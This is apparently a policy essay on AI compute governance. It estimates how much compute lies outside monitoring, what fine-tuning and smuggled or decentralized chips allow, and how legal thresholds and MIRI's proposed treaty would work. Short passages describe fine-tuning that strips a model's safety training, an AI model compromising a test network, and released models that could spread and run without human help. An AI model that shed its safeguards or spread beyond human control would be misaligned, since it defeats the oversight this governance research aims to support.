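Smaller models run quickly on hardware that people buy for games. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that one RTX 5090 graphics card, which cost less than $2,500, could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2025, and OpenAI's o1, released nearly eight months before, scored 52. On LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, Google's Gemma 3 overtook the first version of GPT-4o ten months after GPT-4o's release. The Qwen and Gemma models each have about 30 billion parameters, which take up roughly 15 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter.

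Epoch AI warns that the lag may be longer in real use than on benchmarks, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. Small models also tend to lose more broad knowledge than mathematical skill, as happened with the smaller models DeepSeek trained on R1's answers.

The lag may have grown since then. In *The Desktop Frontier*, a conference talk about running models on personal hardware, Osman (2026) forecast that in roughly 18 months an RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 was three to four months behind the closed model it matched, so the card would then be nearly two years behind the frontier.

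A rough calculation for K3 gives a similar result. Its files would have to shrink 49-fold to fit into 32 gigabytes. If the size needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, the rate Puri measured, this would take 20 months. But Puri measured that rate on much weaker models and popular benchmarks, so it may not hold for K3's abilities. Even a two-year lag would be short compared with the six years an outsider might need to train such a model from scratch.

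### The cost of changing a model

Someone who has the parameters can also change them. Suppose a group fine-tunes K3 on a billion tokens of new text, far more than the 1,000 worked examples used for s1. By the usual formula, this takes

6 × 1.04e11 × 1e9 ≈ 6e20 FLOP

or less than 0.01% of K3's pre-training compute. At 40% utilisation, 32 H100s would finish in 14 hours, for about $900 in rent. At a tenth of that speed, they would still finish within a week.

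Memory may be a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter and stores extra numbers for each one. Spheron AI, which also rents out chips, estimates that full fine-tuning needs about four times as much memory as running the model. At 16-bit precision, that is about 24,000 gigabytes, or the memory of 300 H100s. Another method, called LoRA, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. It needs only about 50% more memory than running the model, so it would just fit on Hyperstack's 32 H100s.

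Fine-tuning can undo a developer's safety training or add a missing skill. If a released model needs m more FLOP of training to become dangerous, an outsider has to supply only m, however much compute the developer used. Controls on training then work only if m is larger than U, the compute outside control. If U is 1e24 FLOP, outsiders have at most a tenth of the compute used to pre-train K3, so they could not build it. But turning V3 into the reasoning model R1 took only about 5% as much chip time as training V3. The same share of K3's pre-training compute would be 5e23 to 1e24 FLOP, which these outsiders would have.

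Some dangerous capabilities could still take a lot of compute to add to an existing model. If the developer kept the relevant knowledge out of the training data, an outsider would have to find that data and train the model on it. Training the model to do long tasks through large-scale reinforcement learning would require chips and suitable practice tasks.

Modifying a model requires less and less human expertise, because models can now do some of the work themselves. PostTrainBench tests how well an AI agent can improve another model through post-training. Moonshot reports that K3 scored 36.6 on it, slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading closed model, and lower than Claude Fable 5, which scored 41.4.

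Legal thresholds based on training compute work poorly for modifications to existing models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the rules in the European Union, the United States and Britain, and finds that none of the three has an independent technical way to check whether developers have used fine-tuning or distillation to get around a threshold.

### Whether the cost of training still matters

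Byrnes thinks the cost of training matters little for governance because trained models can leak. Even if only a few closely watched companies could train a human-level system, he expects its parameters to reach the dark web sooner or later. Many people could then fine-tune the system, which he considers about as risky as training a new one.

This argument is strong once the first dangerous model exists, but much weaker as a case against controlling training, because a model can't leak until someone has trained it. If training takes more compute than outsiders have, a government that prevents a handful of large runs also prevents every copy. Barnett concludes from much the same facts that governments should stop dangerous models from being trained at all, because controlling their use afterwards would mean finding and monitoring even small clusters.

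He thinks deleting a dangerous model would not solve the problem, because its developer could not prove to other countries that every copy was gone. Ordinary training spreads copies over many chips and saves many intermediate versions. A thief with access could also steal a copy quickly. K3's files would take three and a half hours to transfer at 1 gigabit per second.

Leaks and releases also shorten the delay that a high R creates. In the earlier example, outsiders had to wait more than six years to train the system themselves. Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by less than a year. If companies kept publishing their models at this pace, outsiders could run a dangerous system within a year of its invention. Companies might refuse to publish a model they knew to be dangerous, but they would have to recognise the danger before publication.

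### How much more compute improves the results

A single copy of a model that answers one question at a time uses little compute. The best results increasingly come from models that reason at length, make several attempts or divide a task among many copies. The computation this takes is roughly

running FLOP = 2 × active parameters × tokens per copy × copies

Moonshot ran K3 at its highest reasoning setting for all the scores on its model card. K3's predecessor, Kimi K2.6, can reportedly direct 300 helper copies at once. ThakiCloud's *Kimi K2.6* repeats this claim without testing it.

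Much of the recent progress on benchmarks was possible only with models that cost more to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025), an MIT study, found this by collecting current and past prices for running models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. It also found that the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. Because prices also reflect competition and cheaper chips, the compute needed for a given score must have fallen more slowly.

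More attempts also help with tasks that a model completes only sometimes, though not with tasks it can't complete at all. K3 took over AISI's small, weakly defended network in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, it would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.9). The most reliable closed models, which succeeded six or seven times out of ten, would need two or three. An attacker could therefore make up for a weaker model with about ten times as many attempts, although real defenders might notice the failures.

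### Whether controls could cover use as well

If the most dangerous uses of a model take a lot of compute, chip controls could limit them even after the parameters have leaked. Barnett raises this possibility, noting that such uses might be feasible only on large clusters that governments already monitor. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them, so anyone who wanted to run a very large number of copies would also have to compete with paying customers for chips.

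How much this helps depends on how many copies a danger requires. Suppose each copy of K3 writes 50 tokens per second, and that the chips reach 10% of their peak speed, since generating text uses them less efficiently than training does:

| Copies of K3 | Computation (FLOP/s) | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1e13 | At least 20, to hold the model |
| 300 | 3e15 | About 32 |
| 1 million | 1e19 | About 100,000 |

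Running a million copies would take a cluster with a peak speed of about 1e20 FLOP/s. According to Ansari, the 2023 US executive order required cloud companies to report clusters above this size that also had fast enough internal networks. But on these assumptions, the 32 chips that comfortably hold one copy of K3 could run about 300 copies, and they would be 3,000 times below the reporting threshold.

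Many dangers need far fewer than a million copies. Guiding a novice through making a pathogen might take one copy and a series of conversations. AISI's hacking tests cost about $1 to $168 per attempt, so an attacker could pay for hundreds of attempts without renting anything that looks unusual. Controls on use would help more against dangers that grow with the number of copies, such as an AI workforce competing with a whole company or army.

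Automated AI research might take many copies of a model or only a few. A company with a million copies would do far more research than an outsider with 300, and it would have more chips for experiments. But many past improvements in algorithms needed only small experiments, so 300 copies might still find some improvements. Barnett is especially worried about models that can automate AI research, because just running them could improve algorithms quickly.

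Any protection from the amount of compute needed to run a model would also be temporary. Suppose a result takes 3,200 H100s to produce today and an outsider has 32. If the compute needed fell as fast as the prices in *The Price of Progress*, the outsider could produce the same result in two to three years, or later if it fell more slowly. Distillation can also train a model to do with little compute what previously took a lot.

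Governments would also have to tell dangerous use from ordinary use. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training among other workloads with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Recognising harmful use is harder, because a model that attacks a network and a model that repairs one put much the same load on the chips. Barnett suggests either detecting forbidden kinds of work or verifying that the chips run only approved models. Someone with 32 chips of their own could avoid both checks, unless the government knew where those chips were.

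## How much compute lies outside any control

The 1e24 FLOP used so far for U, the compute outside control, is only an example. The real value depends on how many chips an unmonitored group can gather and how long it can keep them running.

### What a cluster of a given size can train

At 40% utilisation, clusters of different sizes can perform the following amounts of computation:

| Hardware | Three months (FLOP) | Two years (FLOP) |
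|---|---|---|
| One RTX 4090 gaming card | 5e20 | 4e21 |
| One H100 | 3e21 | 2.5e22 |
| 16 H100s | 5e22 | 4e23 |
| 1,000 H100s | 3e24 | 2.5e25 |
| 10,000 H100s | 3e25 | 2.5e26 |

The figures for the gaming card assume the 16-bit speed of its matrix circuits. In three months, 1,000 H100s could do roughly as much computation as it took to train DeepSeek-V3, and 10,000 could do more than it took to train GPT-4.

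The two-year column is less useful than it looks, because a group that starts a two-year run commits itself to the methods of the day it starts. If it waits, it can begin with better ones. Suppose the compute requirement, R, falls by a factor a each year and the group's hardware stays the same. The group then reaches R soonest with a run that lasts

L = 1 / ln(a)

years. This is about 11 months if R falls threefold a year and about 5 months if it falls tenfold. Epoch AI similarly finds economic reasons to expect that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. Longer runs would make sense if algorithmic progress stopped, for example because governments had restricted research.

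Counting chips can also mislead because newer chips are more powerful. The figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that one B200, an Nvidia chip two years newer than the H100, counts as about 2.5 H100s. A cluster of 400 B200s therefore belongs in the row for 1,000 H100s.

### Whether 16 H100s could reach 1e24 FLOP

The row for 16 H100s matters because MIRI has proposed a treaty that would monitor clusters from about that size upwards. It calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to perform 1e24 FLOP. That is correct only if the chips run at their full 16-bit speed the whole time:

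1e24 / (16 × 1e15) ≈ 6.3e7 seconds, or about two years

At 40% utilisation, the same computation takes about five years.

MIRI may have assumed 8-bit training. The treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), estimates the cost of training runs by assuming 50% utilisation on 8-bit numbers. Half an H100's 8-bit speed equals its full 16-bit speed, which gives the 730 days. But 50% is optimistic for 8-bit training. DeepSeek got only about 23% when it trained V3, and at that rate 16 H100s would need more than four years.

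The correction makes a cluster of this size look less dangerous, but such a cluster is very hard to find because two servers draw only about 20 kilowatts before cooling. MIRI doubts that governments could monitor clusters this small reliably. A single server with eight B200s has the computing power of about 20 H100s and would already exceed the limit.

### How concentrated the chips are

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips with the combined power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Because chips take some months to install, the equivalent of perhaps 12 to 16 million H100s was running. Epoch AI expected the total sold to roughly triple again in 2026. It converts chips to H100 equivalents by comparing their peak speeds on 8-bit numbers, as its *AI Chip Owners* explains.

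By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of this stock, up from 63% in early 2024. The next largest owners are also easy to identify. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had about 850,000 H100-equivalents, and xAI had about 550,000 in two data centres in Memphis. Barnett, citing Pilz and others (2025) and Epoch AI's data, writes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI computing power.

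That makes most of the stock easy to find, but the 29% that the five companies did not own still comes to 5.8 million H100-equivalents. For Nvidia's chips alone, Epoch AI cannot fully break down who owns about a quarter of the total. Nvidia makes most of the world's AI chips, so that quarter is at least 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Smaller cloud companies may own more than half of it, and many of them work on projects promoted by governments outside the United States.

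The remainder is also growing, even though its share has fallen. The world's stock tripled in 2025, so it was about 6.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. If the five companies then owned at least 63%, everyone else had at most 2.5 million, less than half of what they had a year later. Barnett warns for this reason that a government should watch the absolute number of untracked chips as well as their share. Very small shares would be enough for a large training run:

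| Share of the stock at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Three-month run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200,000 | 6e26 |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 6e25 |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 6e24 |
| 0.0016% | 320 | 1e24 |

So a run of 1e24 FLOP in three months takes about one in every 60,000 chips. The table assumes that one group has all these chips and can connect them, which becomes much harder as the number of chips rises.

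Public data do not show what share of the stock is in small clusters. Epoch AI's figures record who owns the chips, and its map of large data centres covers less than half of the world's AI compute. Twenty thousand chips in one building would look the same in the ownership data as twenty thousand spread over a thousand universities, but only the chips in one building could easily be used to train a single large model.

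Use is also less concentrated than ownership, because the biggest owners rent out many of their chips. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimates. Even if only 16 million were running, nearly 10 million were left for everything else, from recommending videos to serving thousands of cloud customers. Even when a government knows where these chips are, it depends on the cloud company to find out who is training what.

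Without such checks, money is the main limit. At $2 an hour each, 10,000 H100s cost about $43 million to rent for three months and would perform 3e25 FLOP. That is well below the 1e26 FLOP threshold in the revoked US reporting rule for general-purpose models.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's. If one developer had all these chips, a three-month training run could reach 2e27 FLOP, four times the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

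Epoch AI's estimate combines two calculations. The first starts from indictments and press reports about chips that left legitimate supply chains, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers that total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected cases, guessing that between 10% and 80% of smuggling is detected. This gives about 530,000. The second calculation starts from the market inside China, where reselling these chips is legal, and multiplies the number of sellers by the amount each one handles, which gives about 700,000.

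The two results are close, but both depend heavily on guesses, and the guess about detection alone could change the first result several-fold. Other estimates provide little independent support. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smuggled chips made up 1% to 40% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. Epoch AI borrowed much of its market calculation from CNAS, and a third estimate, by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, also builds on CNAS's figures.

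U depends more on how many chips a single buyer can get than on the total. Epoch AI collected reporting on one seller whose customers ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time, and another who described an order for 2,000. A broker arranged a $120 million order of about 2,400 chips for a Chinese appliance company. In three months, 300 H100s could perform 9e23 FLOP and 2,400 could perform 7e24. The order for 2,400 was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia, which suggests that bigger purchases are harder to hide.

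Much larger amounts may have moved through a few channels. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations in Epoch AI's database, and there is no evidence that these chips ended up in one cluster.

Smuggled chips are outside American export controls, but most are probably in ordinary Chinese data centres, which the Chinese government could inspect. Whether they count towards U therefore depends on whether China takes part in compute controls.

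### Gaming cards and training over the internet

Epoch AI's totals cover chips designed for AI data centres and leave out gaming cards. A million cards as fast as the RTX 4090 would together match the peak speed of 165,000 H100s. But gaming cards are in people's homes, where internet connections are thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 with the standard method over typical home connections would take 5,000 years.

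Researchers have since found ways to train with far less communication, and several groups have used them to train models on computers in many places. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe the best test of what gaming cards can do. Their company, Pluralis Research, let volunteers join and leave while it trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The run took 40 days and used 330 computers, most of them with consumer cards. By the usual formula it came to

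6 × 8.6e9 × 5e11 ≈ 2.6e22 FLOP

The volunteers' 330 computers had a combined peak speed equal to that of roughly 40 H100s, and the run used about 22% of it. The method works, but about 20 H100s at 40% utilisation, which would fit in two or three servers, could have done the same work in the same time.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger run, on data-centre chips, that trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens, using about 4.8e23 FLOP. In March 2026 the paper called it the largest run of its kind. The model scored 67% on MMLU, slightly more than Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text. According to Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026), there were about 20 participants, each with eight B200s. Together they had the computing power of around 400 H100s. Because the run pooled small clusters of data-centre chips, it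 is little evidence of what gaming cards could do.

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used 6e22 to 6e23 FLOP. The upper end is about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. The compute used in such runs had grown roughly 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, training over the internet would catch up with frontier training in about five and a half years. Neither of the two 2026 runs shows 20-fold growth, since Covenant-72B's compute is within Epoch AI's range for 2025 and the Pluralis model's is below it.

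Epoch AI thinks the number of computers people contribute will limit these projects more than internet speed will. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4e18 operations per second at its peak, enough for about 2e25 FLOP in 100 days. The computers that maintain Bitcoin cost around $30 billion, and AI hardware worth that much could train a model with 3e27 FLOP. From these figures, Epoch AI concludes that runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold, but it does not expect them to reach the frontier this decade.

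The upper figure is a very loose guide. People run Bitcoin hardware because it pays them directly, and nobody has shown that training a shared model would pay as well. Some of the computation would also be wasted. Epoch AI estimates, by extrapolating from small experiments, that splitting training among 10,000 participants could require six times as much compute for the same result. A project the size of Folding@home would then achieve about as much as a single cluster using 3.5e24 FLOP.

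These projects also recruit in public, and Pluralis published a live dashboard of its run. A government could easily learn that such a run existed, but stopping it could mean dealing with participants in many countries. Large companies may also spread training over several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a run using 10 gigawatts could be split among a dozen sites. Each site would be one of the largest data centres in the world, so splitting a run this way adds nothing to U.

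### A range for late 2026

The value of U depends on who is training and what the controls miss:

| Who trains the model | H100-equivalents | Time | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group that can hide only 16 H100s | 16 | Nine months | 1.5e23 |
| A buyer with one ordinary order from China's resale market | 300 | Three months | 9e23 |
| A buyer with the order for 2,400 chips | 2,400 | Nine months | 2e25 |
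| A cloud customer with $43 million, if nobody checks | 10,000 | Three months | 3e25 |
| A state outside the controls, with a tenth of China's estimated compute | 200,000 | Three months | 6e26 |

A reasonable estimate of the compute a private group could use outside any control is 1e24 to 3e25 FLOP, with a middle value of about 5e24, or about 540 H100s running for nine months. This assumes that governments monitor the large data centres and that cloud companies check their biggest customers, neither of which happens consistently today.

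U is unlikely to be much below 1e24, because to push it lower, governments would have to find almost every cluster of a few hundred chips. Such a cluster draws about 400 kilowatts before cooling, which is within the range of an ordinary commercial building. Reaching 3e25 in three months takes 10,000 H100s, which would cost about $250 million at $25,000 each and draw 13 megawatts. A private group could hardly hide a cluster that large from a government looking for it, but a smaller cluster could get close to the same total by running longer.

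Cloud checks affect the estimate more than anything else a single government can change. If cloud companies don't ask what their customers are training, the upper limit is the compute a customer can afford, and $430 million would buy 3e26 FLOP. The size of the largest cluster that can go unnoticed matters almost as much, because U is proportional to it. Year-to-year changes in chip prices matter less. AI chips have typically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, although the hourly price of renting one rose by about 30% in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

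The range does not apply to states. China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, counting smuggled chips, so a Chinese project could exceed 1e26 FLOP with a small part of the country's hardware. If controls leave out a major power, U is therefore within about one order of magnitude of F, the largest run anyone can carry out.

For private groups, compute in this range shortens the wait. In the earlier example, R starts at 1e27 FLOP and falls threefold a year, which gives a wait of 6.3 years. The wait becomes 4.8 years if outsiders have 5e24 FLOP and 3.2 years if they have 3e25 FLOP. If R falls tenfold a year, the wait drops from 3.0 years to 2.3 and 1.5 years, respectively.

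## Setting a compute limit when the dangerous level is unknown

No government knows R for any catastrophic capability, but several have written compute thresholds into law. These thresholds determine which developers must test their models and report on them, so a badly chosen number does limited damage. A ban on large training runs is riskier, because it prevents a dangerous system only if R is higher than the limit.

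### Thresholds in current law

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 1e23 | Document the model and follow copyright rules |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 1e25 | Notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure |
| California's SB 53 | 1e26 | Publish safety information about new models and report critical incidents |
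| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 1e26 | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents |

None of these laws bans a training run because of its size. The lower EU threshold applies only to models that can do many kinds of task (Digital Magazin, *Neu*). The law presumes that a model above the higher threshold has "high impact capabilities" (European Commission, *Article 51*). A developer can try to show that such a model poses no systemic risk (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*), and the Commission can decide that a model below that threshold does pose one.

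These numbers do not come from an estimate of where danger begins. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and 1e25 FLOP was close to the largest training runs of 2023. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) quotes the Commission's explanation that the capabilities of models above this level "are not yet well enough understood". The revoked US executive order set its threshold at 1e26 FLOP, more than any model known at the time had used in training, and California and New York use the same number. A reader commenting on MIRI's proposed limits suspects that political feasibility influenced the legal limits more than safety analysis did.

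That may be acceptable for testing rules, since new dangers will probably appear first in the largest models. But a fixed compute limit goes out of date. Epoch AI counted 33 models above 1e25 FLOP by mid-2025, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 by the end of 2028, 81 of them above 1e26. Regulators would then have to supervise many models far behind the frontier.

The EU threshold may also miss capable models. GLM-5.2 matches the best closed models of February 2026 on short hacking tasks, but its pre-training took about 7e24 FLOP, so it exceeds the threshold only if its post-training took another 3e24. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. The July 2026 amendments to the Act did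 not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

The EU and California count post-training compute towards their thresholds. Heim and Koessler advised against this in 2024, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. Developers now use far more compute for reinforcement learning, so that reason is much weaker.

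A threshold could also move automatically. Heim and Koessler suggest, for example, setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, or 5e25 FLOP if that run is Grok 4's. This would keep attention on the newest models and spare most small developers. But the threshold would rise with the largest runs even as R fell, so it could not keep a fixed dangerous capability out of reach.

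### Whether compute is a good guide to risk

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that current compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her first reason is that capability also depends on data, architecture and post-training. Cohere gives the example of Llama-3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B, an older model with more than 20 times as many parameters. The difference in training compute is smaller, because the Llama model was trained on much more text per parameter.

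Risk also depends on how people use a model. A model that summarises patients' notes in a hospital can do more harm than a similar one that searches a historical archive. Cohere compares a compute threshold to judging the danger of electricity by its wattage alone, regardless of whether it powers a refrigerator or runs through a loose live wire. Developers could also stay just below a threshold and improve their models in other ways.

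One of those ways is to use more compute to run the model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model below a training threshold as capable as one above it. A threshold that included running compute would be harder to apply, because the same model could be above it for one user and below it for another. However, a GPT-4-level model might be unable to make good use of most of a 100,000-fold increase in running compute.

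Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a crude measure of risk but defend it as a first filter. A developer can calculate it before training starts, and outsiders can check it. Regulators can then require tests of models above the threshold and use the results to decide which precautions are needed. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that without this filter, every new model would need tests that many start-ups could not afford.

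This is a good defence of laws like those in Europe and California, as long as other rules cover dangerous models that need little compute, such as some biological tools. Cohere's main alternative, a threshold based on benchmark scores, can be applied only after the model has been trained. But the defence does not extend to a ban under which compute alone decides what people may build. Heim and Koessler say that compute alone should generally not determine the final safety measures.

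### A treaty that would ban runs above 1e24 FLOP

The treaty that MIRI proposed in November 2025 would use compute in exactly this way:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 1e24 FLOP | Banned |
| Training between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP | Requires advance approval and monitoring |
| Post-training above 1e23 FLOP | Banned, including for existing models |
| Owning a cluster larger than 16 H100s | Allowed only in a monitored facility |
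| Research that makes general AI more capable or much cheaper to train | Restricted or banned |

People could keep using existing models, including those trained with more than 1e24 FLOP. The treaty would also allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. The United States and China would lead it, and a technical body would update its limits, subject to veto by the two countries.

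The main limit is less than a third of the compute used for DeepSeek-V3 and a five-hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4. The post-training limit would have ruled out R1-Zero, DeepSeek's first reasoning model, which took about 1.3e23 FLOP. An H100 at 40% utilisation would need more than nine months to reach the monitoring threshold of 1e22 FLOP, so hobbyists are unlikely to cross it by accident.

Anyone planning a monitored run would have to submit its code, data and expected compute. According to MIRI's *Summary*, American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run, and the technical body could pause it later. Monitored runs could use only algorithms from before the treaty. If inspectors found a newer one, they would know that someone had broken the research rules.

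MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists, and by then it may be too late to contain it. MIRI accepts that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher, and that the amount cannot be calculated from scaling laws.

MIRI thinks the dangerous level may be close. In late 2025, AI companies said they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. MIRI also thought it plausible that AI could do frontier AI research on its own within a couple of years. It expected the treaty to take one or two years to come into force, by which time a run of 1e24 FLOP would produce a better model than in 2025.

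The argument for caution is that a limit set too high does more harm than one set too low. If the limit is too low, people lose useful AI until governments raise it, but if it is too high, someone may build a system that nobody can control. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and says the right decision is to brake hard.

The comparison leaves out the downsides of slowing AI development. Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would mean giving up beneficial AI, ending the American lead and creating some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They accept these downsides because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. Someone who thinks the chance is far lower, or expects more capable AI to prevent other catastrophes, could accept the same reasoning about uncertainty and still choose a higher limit.

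### The gamble behind the numbers

MIRI calls its limit a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence with 1e24 FLOP and the methods available before the treaty. For language models, the bet looks fairly safe, because training runs about 500 times larger have not produced a superintelligence.

The limit is much less safe for methods outside deep learning, the current approach based on large neural networks. It equals Cotra's literal estimate of the computation in a human lifetime, and Byrnes's figures give about 6e22 FLOP for 20 years of learning. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such methods would probably need far less compute and that the treaty would fail if one succeeded, so it would have to prevent people from discovering them.

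MIRI is also betting that secret research after the treaty would not make 1e22 FLOP enough to build dangerous AI. But its rule on clusters would let owners of 16 H100s stay unmonitored, and at 40% utilisation those chips would perform 1e22 FLOP in 18 days and 1.5e23 in nine months. The treaty would therefore be safe from unmonitored clusters of this size only if the secret methods needed more than about 1.5e23 FLOP, rather than just 1e22.

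### Whether the limits are too low or too high

One reader of the proposal argued that it could safely allow larger unmonitored clusters. At 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to repeat a run of 5e26 FLOP:

5e26 / (16 × 1e15 × 0.5) ≈ 6.3e10 seconds

The reader thought it would be enough to keep outsiders 50 years away from a run of that size, since no such run has caused a catastrophe. If algorithms become ten times more efficient, a cluster of about 64 H100s would meet that standard, because 2,000 / (10 × 4) is 50.

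The assumption of a tenfold improvement is the weak point. If the compute requirement falls threefold a year, it falls tenfold in about two years. In one year, 64 H100s at 50% utilisation can perform 1e24 FLOP. The compute needed to match today's largest run would fall to that level after 5.7 years at threefold a year, or 2.7 years at tenfold. The reader's number is reasonable only if the treaty almost stops algorithmic progress, as the research restrictions are meant to do.

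Today's frontier models have not caused a catastrophe, and MIRI agrees that they are not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. It hopes that the dangerous level lies above them but does not know how far above, so as a precaution it would keep new models below the frontier. Because people could still use the stronger models that already exist, they would lose only future improvements.

Another reader thinks the limit may be far too high, since a superintelligence might take only 1e20 FLOP. One H100 at full speed could perform that many operations in about 28 hours. The reader argued that a plan should not depend on enforcing a limit of 1e20, which would be nearly impossible, and did not ask MIRI to lower its limit that far. This principle is sound, because lowering a limit helps only if R lies between the old limit and the new one and inspectors can find the runs in between. If R is already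 1e20, superintelligence can be prevented only if nobody finds the method.

### Lowering the limits or restricting research

Even a limit that is right today will become too high if R keeps falling. Governments can lower the limit at the same pace, or they can try to slow the research that lowers R.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel could run a broad set of tests and lower the limit whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than before. For example, DeepSeek-V3 at least matched GPT-4 with less than a sixth of its compute, so a panel that had started from GPT-4 would have divided its limit by at least six. Because such tests are still imprecise, the paper also calls for a substantial safety margin.

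The permitted size of unmonitored clusters would have to shrink too. If 16 H100s were exactly the right limit today, it would soon reach the size of a single chip:

| Yearly fall in R | Years until the limit is one H100 | Years until it is one RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| 10 times | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 60 times | 0.7 | 1.1 |

Small companies and universities would come under inspection first. MIRI says that 16 H100s is about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor gaming computers in people's homes, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and think would be wrong even if it were. Heim and Koessler describe a milder form of this problem in ordinary regulation. Regulators can lower the threshold to keep covering dangerous capabilities, which puts the burden of compliance on start-ups and academics, or raise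 it to spare them and accept more risk.

Governments could restrict research without regulating home computers. The treaty would restrict work on better training methods for general AI, on training across many locations and on more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. Governments would interview them and protect whistleblowers. MIRI cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. Under that act, some nuclear information is secret from the moment someone produces it.

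This would harm ordinary users, because general AI would stop improving and chips would improve more slowly. Researchers would lose much of their freedom to choose topics and publish results. A government could also misuse its power to track researchers and inspect computers. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because if a private company built a controllable superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people could end up in charge of it.

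Restricting research might prevent sudden jumps in efficiency, which lowering the compute limit cannot do. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer reduced the compute needed about sevenfold in a single step, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A panel that revises limits cannot react to such a jump before people start using it. But the estimate of tens of thousands of researchers covers people who can advance today's methods. A completely different method could come from someone working on small models whom no government is watching, so enforcement would be weakest against the discovery that most threatens the treaty.

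### Which losses of control governments could reverse

Barnett, who co-wrote the treaty proposal, lists 15 developments that could make it impossible or much harder for governments to restrain AI later. He rates each by how easily they could undo it:

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Chip owners learn to evade monitoring; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; states are unwilling to punish violations |
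| Difficult to reverse | Existing chips spread too widely to track; new chip production becomes hard to track; people can train models across many small clusters; research restrictions fail; society comes to depend on AI; power shifts among more countries, or the United States and China go to war |
| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithms keep improving; new methods or more running compute get around training limits; someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; someone releases a model that can spread and run without human help |

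The bottom row contains ideas and software, which people can copy at almost no cost. Most of the top row depends on political decisions that later leaders can change. Chips are in between, because a government could find and collect hidden ones, but only with a great deal of political support. Barnett is more pessimistic about chips in his discussion than in his table, saying that their widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible.

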